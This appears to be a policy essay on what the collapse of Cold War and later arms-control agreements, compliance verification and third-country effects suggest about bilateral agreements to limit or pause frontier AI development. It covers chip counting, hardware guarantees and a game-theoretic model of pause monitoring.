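Barack Obama's administration publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but stayed in it. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both sides suspended their participation that day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

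Trump also complained that China was outside the treaty and free to build the missiles it banned. Russian officials began making the same complaint in the 1990s, when China fielded new short-range missiles, according to Shephard Media's *US withdrawal from INF upsets China*. By 2004, according to the American account, senior Russians were asking whether Washington would like to leave the treaty together. China's build-up may therefore have contributed to Russia's alleged cheating. A government that wants a banned weapon because of a third country, but prefers that its treaty partner stay bound, has a motive to cheat instead of leaving.

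The United States tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 kilometres on 18 August 2019, just 16 days after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lapsed. Rebuilding the capability it had given up took longer, and the US Army did not send a launcher for such missiles abroad until 2024.

### New START, 2010–2026

New START ended without either side withdrawing. Its ten-year term could be extended by no more than five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), each side could deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads, on at most 700 missiles and bombers. The first Trump administration left office without agreeing on an extension, but the Biden administration and Moscow agreed to the full five years in January 2021, days before the treaty would have expired.

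The United States and Russia had carried out 328 on-site inspections under New START, by the State Department's count, when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020. They never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, saying that Washington was obstructing Russian inspections in the United States. The State Department concluded in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by keeping inspectors out. The following month, Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that he could not let Americans visit nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits, but for the treaty's last three years neither side could check the other's compliance through on-site inspections.

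In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he answered Putin before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia and the United States now have no binding limits on their nuclear warheads, which RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, estimates are roughly 90% of the world's total.

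The two sides, which had managed the problem by themselves since 1972, quickly agreed that they needed new talks, but not on who should take part. Washington wants to include China because China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026). China refuses to join because its arsenal is still much smaller than the other two. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account, so the problem now involves five governments. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the news agency's reporting, reports that American officials met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the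 Chinese the next day.

Seven months later, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that the negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and agreed on no cuts, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, so the declaration could still lead to an agreement.

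### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994–2002

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In October 1994, it signed the Agreed Framework, a political commitment rather than a treaty, with the United States. North Korea froze its working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger unfinished reactors, and the plant where it could extract plutonium for bombs. International inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two new reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in the meantime.

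The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. The American side of the bargain ran late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. That October, American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second way to make material for a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, but Pyongyang later denied having made the admission. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it declared it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed one day's notice was enough because it had used up the rest of the required three months in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

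North Korea abandoned both the Agreed Framework, a two-party deal, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had nearly 190 members, within a few weeks. The treaty stayed in force for everyone else, which was valuable, but after that it did no more than the Agreed Framework to restrain North Korea. A treaty's survival among its other members may not help much if the aim is to change what one country does.

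Part of the bilateral deal's effect lasted. The two large reactors deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never completed them, so it has had far less plutonium than they would have produced.

### Four causes

All four agreements ended for more than one reason. The table lists the causes separately, but their relative weight is a matter of judgment.

| Agreement | Change of leader | Alleged cheating | Quarrel on another matter | Third country's arms |
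|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Contributed: Bush was keener on missile defence than Clinton | No part in the American notice | No | Main stated reason |
| INF Treaty | Contributed: Obama had made the same accusation and stayed | Main stated reason | Minor: relations were already poor | Contributed: China's missiles |
| New START | Prolonged it: Biden agreed to extend | Limited to the refusal of inspections | Kept inspections from resuming: the war in Ukraine | Blocked a replacement: China's build-up |
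| Agreed Framework | Contributed: Bush distrusted the deal | Main stated reason | No | No |

A change of leader was never enough on its own to end an agreement. The ABM Treaty survived five changes of American president and ended after the sixth, and the change from Trump to Biden in 2021 kept New START from expiring. New leaders contributed to an agreement's end when they inherited a grievance their predecessors had tolerated.

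Adding more parties would not have removed most of these causes. A new president can also leave a multilateral treaty, as the American departures from the Paris climate agreement show, and members of large treaties also cheat. A quarrel is somewhat less dangerous in a larger treaty, because an international inspectorate can keep working while two members are not talking to each other. The only cause that comes directly from having two parties is the arms of a third country, which played a part in three of the four cases. Bringing that country into the treaty requires its consent, and China has refused.

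### How often treaties end

An expiry date is normal in an agreement and not necessarily a sign of failure. In a random sample of 146 treaties registered with the United Nations, Barbara Koremenos found that two-thirds had a limited duration, including nearly 80% of economic agreements and 44% of human rights agreements. Helfer notes that many bilateral agreements run for an initial term and then end unless the parties have extended them, expressly or tacitly. Many agreements also let a party leave early. A later study of 142 agreements by Koremenos and Allison Nau found that 60% had a withdrawal clause, although more than half of those on security did not. In a larger sample that Koremenos compiled afterwards, 70% had a withdrawal clause and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation without leaving.

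Governments seldom use their right to leave a treaty. Helfer's 2005 study counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost any members. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded in the first five years after the war. A two-party agreement ends when either party leaves. If the same rule had applied to multilateral treaties, all 191 would have ended.

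Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun argue that governments break alliances early mainly when something important has changed since they signed, such as their relative power, their political systems or their other alliances. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas find that when one state leaves an international organization, others become more likely to follow. That risk does not arise in a two-party deal, because one party's exit ends the agreement.

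None of these studies tests whether bilateral agreements end sooner than multilateral ones. Helfer says in a footnote that the UN's records show far more withdrawals from bilateral treaties, but he left them out of his count. The records of these withdrawals are less complete, and a bilateral withdrawal is a different kind of event because it ends the whole treaty. There are also many more bilateral treaties, so the larger number of withdrawals doesn't show that countries leave them at a higher rate. Koremenos's samples consist mostly of bilateral agreements, but the published percentages compare agreements by subject, not by number of parties.

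The four nuclear agreements lasted about 84 years in total and all ended, which gives a very crude estimate of about 4.8% for the yearly risk of collapse. This is just below 5.8%, the highest risk at which a deal between rivals can last when breaking it first is worth 19 and a year of restraint is worth 2. The true yearly risk of collapse from outside causes is probably lower, because the estimate includes only agreements that ended, and at least two of them broke down over alleged cheating, which the model treats separately.

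### Thirty years of restraint

Agreements between two countries can shape what those countries do for decades, even if the agreements eventually end. The ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years, under seven American presidents, and the INF Treaty for 31. Critics of talks with single countries conclude that such talks do not shape what those countries do in the long run. But anyone who counts these two treaties as failures because they ended is asking for permanence, and would have to dismiss a great many multilateral treaties for the same reason.

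The Agreed Framework is harder to judge, since it lasted only eight years and North Korea built the bomb afterwards. Its value depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without the freeze, North Korea could have been extracting plutonium from the mid-1990s, so the deal probably delayed its arsenal by several years and made it smaller, though this fell well short of what Washington wanted.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI, because limits on missiles still have an effect after they end. The INF Treaty's parties had destroyed the missiles it banned and had to design, build and deploy new ones. A developer that has agreed to pause a training run still has its chips, data and staff, and can start again the day the agreement lapses. An agreement to delay building data centres would take longer to undo, because a country that left it would still have to build them.

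## Checking compliance while the technology changes

The formula for two rivals assumed that each side sees a breach immediately. In practice, a government learns of a breach through its own spies and satellites, or because the other side allows inspections. Few governments want a rival inspecting them closely, even when they have nothing banned to hide.

### What inspectors give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though both would save money. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a government can prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show a rival how to attack the base.

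Inspectors must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, without learning so much that their own government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Suppose a country gains 4 by cheating in secret and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. They must then catch at least 40% of violations. Suppose also that perfect inspection would give the inspecting side a military advantage worth 10, that this advantage shrinks in proportion to the share of violations caught, and that the inspecting side would break the deal to exploit any advantage above 3. Inspectors can then catch no more than 30% of violations, so no deal is possible. If negotiators find procedures that reduce the advantage from perfect inspection to 6, the upper limit rises to 50%, and any detection rate between 40% and 50% will work. The INF Treaty became possible in roughly this way, after negotiators dropped a plan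 for inspections anywhere at any time.

In the model, two rivals could always reach a deal if inspections exposed no sensitive information, however tempting it was to cheat. Each would see the other's cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so neither would risk anything by signing. A strong temptation to cheat makes a deal harder to reach because it calls for closer inspection, which exposes more sensitive information.

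Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons program. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. So Iraq blocked visits that could have cleared it, and officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime, which is a strong claim about a war with several causes.

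The great powers faced the same choice between the world wars. In 1922 and 1930 they limited their battleships without any inspections, since nobody can hide a battleship during the years it takes to build. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, where only inspectors could have checked compliance. British officials opposed inspections partly because inspectors could have revealed that some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

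Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The three settings they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the obstacle is common. It is harder to know how often it decided the outcome by itself, since these rivals also distrusted each other for other reasons. The obstacle can also shrink. In a 2026 book summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, including a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

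### When civil and military uses look alike

Inspectors have a harder job when a weapon resembles something harmless. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and industries use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two versions look alike, but a close look at a widely used technology also reveals secrets about much else. The study has 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

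| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites: the best prospects for a deal | Warships, aircraft, tanks: deals with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites, modern biotechnology: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors.

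In 1966, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a bomb in orbit, and the treaty that banned such weapons the next year needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, satellites had moved into the dead zone, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless.

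Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, which no government will want to show, and both armies and industries will use AI for nearly everything. They call the challenges of controlling it insurmountable.

That verdict may be too strong. Their cases exclude components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. The difficulty they describe also lies in telling military use from civilian use, which a limit on every large training run, whatever its purpose, would not require. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made secret tank forces easy to spot, but the harm to civilian life would probably have been too great. A pause on frontier AI would do the same kind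 of harm, and governments would have to decide how long they were willing to delay advances in medicine, science and commerce.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what governments do with a technology when nobody can verify a limit on the technology itself. The United States and China have already tried this with hacking.

### A promise about conduct: cyber theft, 2015

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets over computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This political commitment did not cover ordinary spying, so the theft of millions of American government personnel files, which officials in Washington had blamed on China that summer, would not have violated it. The two governments agreed to hold regular ministerial talks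 and set up a hotline, but they did not agree to inspections, which would have required each to show a rival the inside of its intelligence service.

In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. The number of networks it saw them break into each month had fallen from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

The promise probably explains only part of the decline, which had begun by the middle of 2014, more than a year earlier. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the 2015 summit it threatened sanctions. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption, which gave officers less freedom to steal for their own profit. In addition, FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. If China replaced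 many careless break-ins with a few skillful ones, the figures would look much the same as if it had kept its promise.

The US Trade Representative found in March 2018 that Chinese cyber theft was continuing. In November, a senior National Security Agency official said China was well outside the bounds of its agreement with the United States. In December, US prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer networks. China denied the accusations. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so Washington had reasons to publicize the accusations, but Britain and several other allies joined in the December accusation.

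At best, the promise reduced theft for two or three years, and it broke down during a trade dispute. Its wording also made violations hard to prove. Under the agreement, a Chinese agency could steal a jet engine design for the air force but not for a state-owned aircraft maker. An investigator who traced the theft to the agency would still have to show whom it was meant to help.

### Counting what satellites could see: SALT I

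Governments can also limit something a rival can see, even if it is only a stand-in for what worries them. In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an agreement, known as SALT I, that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and each side could add some on submarines by retiring older ones. There were no inspectors, but each government promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count launchers.

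Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors to tell them apart. By 1971, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known centers. Both changes probably helped, since better satellite images would have been of little use if missiles and space rockets still looked the same.

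Satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside. The United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in June 1970. Early in the SALT I talks, the Americans proposed banning such missiles if the Soviets accepted inspections, and the Soviets proposed banning their production and deployment but not their testing. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and SALT I put no limit on warheads.

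The United States had 1,710 land- and submarine-based missiles at the end of the 1960s, each able to strike one target. A decade later it still had about 1,710, but they carried more than 7,000 separately aimed warheads. On land, replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. By the mid-1980s it had just under 1,400 land-based missiles, fewer than in 1972, carrying about 6,400 warheads.

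Neither side had to break the agreement to do this. SALT I therefore failed the test of still constraining both sides after the technology changed, at least on warheads. It may still have prevented a larger buildup, because without the freeze both sides could also have built more launchers.

Negotiators found a partial solution. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, so under the SALT II treaty of 1979, every missile counted as carrying as many warheads as its type had released in tests. The rule needed no inspectors, but it came nine years after the first of these missiles were deployed, and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Inspectors began counting warheads on individual missiles only under later treaties such as New START.

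### What inspectors could check in AI

Compute may play the role in an AI agreement that launchers played in SALT I, since chips are physical objects and large training runs need thousands of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with locating the chips. Each country would declare what it has, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This requires no new technology. Alternatively, chips could answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly how far each chip is from each server, but a country that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

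Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre records every job it runs, inspectors rerun a sample to check the records, and the operator shows that too little computing time is left over for a banned training run. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If accurate records account for 6.9 million of these, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a banned run that would need 2 million. But the reruns have to take place in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the code, and none exists.

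Limiting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. Training a large model requires moving enormous amounts of data among thousands of chips, while answering users' questions does not. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be little use for a large training run, and the inspectors would not have to read any code.

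*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes six methods of checking compliance. One is built into the chips, and two use external devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Each method would in principle work alone, so a violator would have to evade all six. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but violators could probably evade the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

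One idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip to prove what the chip has done. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how to stop a manufacturer from producing sabotaged processors. Testers could take apart one device in a thousand. If a country slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, testers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With only 100, the chance would be about 10%. Those odds might be acceptable for detecting a large secret training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise just one device to take a powerful model out of the system.

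### What would remain hidden

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and even their full system would not detect smaller ones. Training methods that spread the work across many sites make this gap more serious. Scher and Thiergart worry that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a run that used to need one huge data centre, so inspectors might have to watch quite small sites.

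Undeclared chips are even harder to check. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by enough to make more than 250 groups of 5,000 chips. Inspectors starting with that much uncertainty could confirm every declared chip and still not know whether a secret project existed. The uncertainty would shrink over time if they also monitored the small number of chip factories, because older chips eventually wear out.

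AI agreements also have a version of the warhead problem, since better algorithms let developers train more capable models without exceeding a fixed limit on training compute. Scher and Thiergart expect such progress to make verification harder. They also think agreements may eventually have to cover how finished models are run and the compute used after a model's initial training.

Scher and Thiergart still believe that countries could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's work gives a reason for caution, since access is what rivals are least willing to grant. The devices that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to confirm compliance without revealing the models, code or data. If they work, they might make a currently impossible AI deal acceptable to both sides, as better procedures did in the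 numerical example above. As of 2025, engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of them.

### A pause with a clock

Even good inspections help only if a country has time to act on what they find. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months. The response window is the time one country has to react after the other secretly breaks the agreement, before the breach becomes decisive. Gan shows that this window can shrink even while both countries comply.

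In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. The leader therefore has 12 months to notice a secret advance and restart.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so each has four times as much after a year. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret program started then would do its own research twice as fast as one started when the pause began. The response window falls to 8.6 months by the end of the first year and 5.7 by the end of the second, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

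A shorter window requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country, racing together is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. If the other side does catch it in time, both go back to racing. With a chance p of getting caught, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − p) + 1p

This equals 2.5 when p is about 32%, so monitoring that misses two violations in three is still enough to deter. But it must reach that 32% before the window closes. If the window is half as long, the monitors must find violations at twice the rate.

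Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to that rate. Under his numbers, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 10.3/w, where w is the response window in months. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5. The deal therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Gain left after that cost |
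|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain reaches zero at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would outweigh the benefit of the pause. The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the pause holds |
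|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

The model stops applying at 31.8 months because so little of the 36-month pause remains that a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. This does not mean that the deal breaks down at that point. The last row shows that two sides with equal compute could not begin a pause, although diplomats might expect equals to agree more easily. The follower would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9 months the deal requires. At half the monitoring cost, even that pair could begin a pause.

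Gan chose the values of pausing, racing and cheating for illustration and does not present these dates as forecasts. He took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He holds the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the pause might last only 12.4 months. Monitors in the model never raise a false alarm. Even when all the conditions hold, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

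One of his two most important assumptions is that a follower that overtakes the paused leader wins something decisive, even if its lead is temporary. With the same numbers, a leader that ignored the cheating for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI better than the best human experts in every field. If only reaching that point first counts, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

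The other is that a country will restart when it catches its rival cheating, even though restarting means a dangerous race. The main example assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the scenario behind it implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first prefer to let the follower cheat. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pause then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

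The model also includes only two countries. Suppose a third country kept advancing, and this lowered the value of pausing together and the value of cheating by 0.3 each but left the value of an open race unchanged. By the same arithmetic, the required window would then be 10.3 months, and the pause would hold for just under six months instead of almost 19.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman consider those costs small and worry about the secrets inspectors could learn. A full account would include both. The pause in Gan's example cannot begin if monitoring costs more than about 1.7 times his baseline. If monitoring cost the baseline amount and the secrets lost were worth three-quarters as much, the total would exceed that limit and there would be no deal. His results are therefore probably too optimistic for two governments that guard their AI programs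 closely, unless devices that protect secrets become available.

Governments may also be slow to act on what they know. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, the US government typically avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty for about five years after accusing Russia of cheating. That delay was tolerable for a treaty on missiles, but in Gan's example a delay of two months shortens the pause by eight months.

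### What more parties would change

Adding countries to an agreement would affect who inspects, who pays and how quickly anyone can respond. It would not make civil and military AI easier to tell apart or stop algorithms from improving.

An international agency could ease the problem of secrets. Coe and Vaynman say that an outside inspector could, in principle, see everything and report only whether a country had complied. Both sides would have to trust the agency to report honestly and to keep spies out. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though they worked for the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency has done better, but Vaynman and Volpe think this is largely because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Even so, West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the agency's inspectors for industrial espionage,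 and governments would have more reason to worry about AI inspectors.

Trustworthy hardware may be easier to design for two parties than for many. In one of Aarne and Petrie's proposals, every operation passes through two security processors, one made by each side, and the device shuts down if their results differ, so neither side has to trust the other's chip. Aarne and Petrie consider this most feasible with two blocs, although other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs would not conspire.

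Two countries would find it difficult to count chips on their own, because the surest place to count them is the factory and the leading factories are in Taiwan. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would eventually have to keep a register of chip plants, chips and data centres. It would not need to include every country, since a small-group agreement with the main suppliers would cover most production. More members could also share the cost of inspections. In Gan's example, halving that cost prolongs the pause more than any other change he tries.

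A larger group would probably be slower to respond. If a council had to confirm a violation before anyone could restart, and this took two months, the pause in Gan's example would fail at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Revising the terms would also take longer. Even with only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union needed seven years after SALT I to agree on how to count multiple warheads. Washington and Beijing could avoid some of this delay by having an international body count chips while each kept the right to act on its own evidence, but each could then also act on a false alarm.

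## Countries outside the deal

A country outside a two-party deal can weaken it in three ways. It can sell what the deal withholds, as Argentina did when it sold grain to the Soviet Union during the American embargo of 1980. It can develop what the deal limits, as China did with the missiles that the INF Treaty banned for its two parties. Or it can host companies that move their work there to escape a restriction, as Malaysia does when Chinese AI developers rent chips there.

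Countries outside a deal can offset its restrictions more easily if they already have a large share of the world's compute. Suppose two countries have 80% of the world's compute and cut theirs by a quarter. The outsiders would have to double their own compute to replace it. If the two countries had 95%, the outsiders would need almost six times what they had. AI chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate a doubling takes nine months and a sixfold increase about two years. But outsiders can grow that fast only if somebody sells them the chips, so a deal is safer when its parties also control the chip supply.

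### Memory chips, 1986–1996

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAMs, the memory chips in computers. American producers accused them of dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the price at home) and said Japan's market was closed to foreign chips. The US Commerce Department prepared duties averaging about 40% on the newer Japanese DRAMs (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). The two governments settled on 30 July 1986, a day before the deadline.

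American chipmakers had foreseen some of the problems that countries outside the deal would cause. Japan first offered a minimum price only for its exports to the United States, and they rejected it. They expected that Japanese companies would sell their surplus chips in other countries and take American sales there, and that computer makers in the United States would pay more for chips than their foreign rivals.

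Under the final agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company's sales to the United States and recalculated it every quarter. For sales to other countries, Japan promised only to monitor costs and export prices. Washington took this as a promise to stop dumping everywhere, but Tokyo later denied having promised that.

The promise to buy foreign chips was just as vague. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan "recognizes" the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies will win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and considers that this "can be realized". The letter was officially secret. According to Irwin, this allowed Japan to deny that it had guaranteed a market share, while the United States held Japan to a commitment whose text it could not publish.

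Sellers soon got around the deal through third countries. Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to make companies cut chip production, and the companies easily evaded its first guidelines. By late September, the American price of a common DRAM had almost doubled, while prices in Asia stayed low. Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew chips to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. A car trunk held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 made one trip worth more than $40,000. In March 1987, the CIA lured a Japanese company's sales agents in Hong Kong into selling below the minimum price, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts.

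In April 1987, Ronald Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million of that total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. Japanese companies then began to follow their ministry's instructions, and by November the United States had lifted all the dumping tariffs. It kept the market-share tariffs until 1991.

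The European Community bought chips but was not part of the deal, and it complained that the United States and Japan were raising the prices it paid. In 1988, a panel of the world trade body GATT ruled that Japan's monitoring of export prices to third countries broke its rules, and Japan said it would stop. A year later, Japan and the Community made their own agreement on minimum prices.

American producers also gained less from the price floors than they had hoped. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the floors hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. They guaranteed high profits to memory makers, and Japanese companies accounted for about 90% of those. The floors did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers got cheaper chips than their foreign competitors.

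South Korean companies gained from price floors that applied only to Japanese companies. Suppose a Japanese company could make a chip for $2 and a Korean newcomer could make one for $2.50. If competition pushed the price down to $2, the newcomer would lose money on every sale. But if Japanese companies had to charge at least $3, the newcomer could charge $2.90, take customers from them and earn 40 cents a chip. Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983 and was the largest producer in the world by 1992. That year Micron, the American company that had filed the first dumping complaint against the Japanese, filed one against the Koreans. The floors were only one cause of Samsung's success. The company also kept investing through the slump of 1985, which drove most American companies out of DRAMs, and demand from computer makers soared a few years later.

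American computer makers forced the two governments to drop the price floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991. The renewal also made the 20% target explicit. The renewed agreement lapsed in 1996. Its looser replacement had no market-share target and created an industry council that other countries' chipmakers could join.

The increase in the foreign share of the Japanese market lasted. The share rose from 8.5% just before the agreement to 20.2% at the end of 1992, and was above a quarter by the mid-1990s. Three American administrations supported the target, so it survived changes of leader. The agreement may not have caused the whole increase. Personal computers were replacing televisions and stereos as the main use for chips, which favored American makers of processors, and the side letter counted all foreign companies, including Korean ones. Korea's lead in memory chips, which neither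 government had negotiated for, has lasted more than thirty years, compared with five for the price floors.

### CoCom and its looser successor

Allies of the United States made many of the goods it kept from the Soviet Union and could have sold them instead. The United States dealt with this through CoCom, a committee in which Japan and most NATO members coordinated their export controls. The allies later replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader group whose members also agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods but are much freer to sell them.

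| | CoCom, 1949–1994 | Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 by the end, all American allies | 42, including Russia but not China |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Who approves a sensitive sale | All members, so any one can block it | The exporting country alone |
| If another member has refused the same sale | The sale cannot go ahead | The seller need only report it afterwards, and only for the more sensitive goods |

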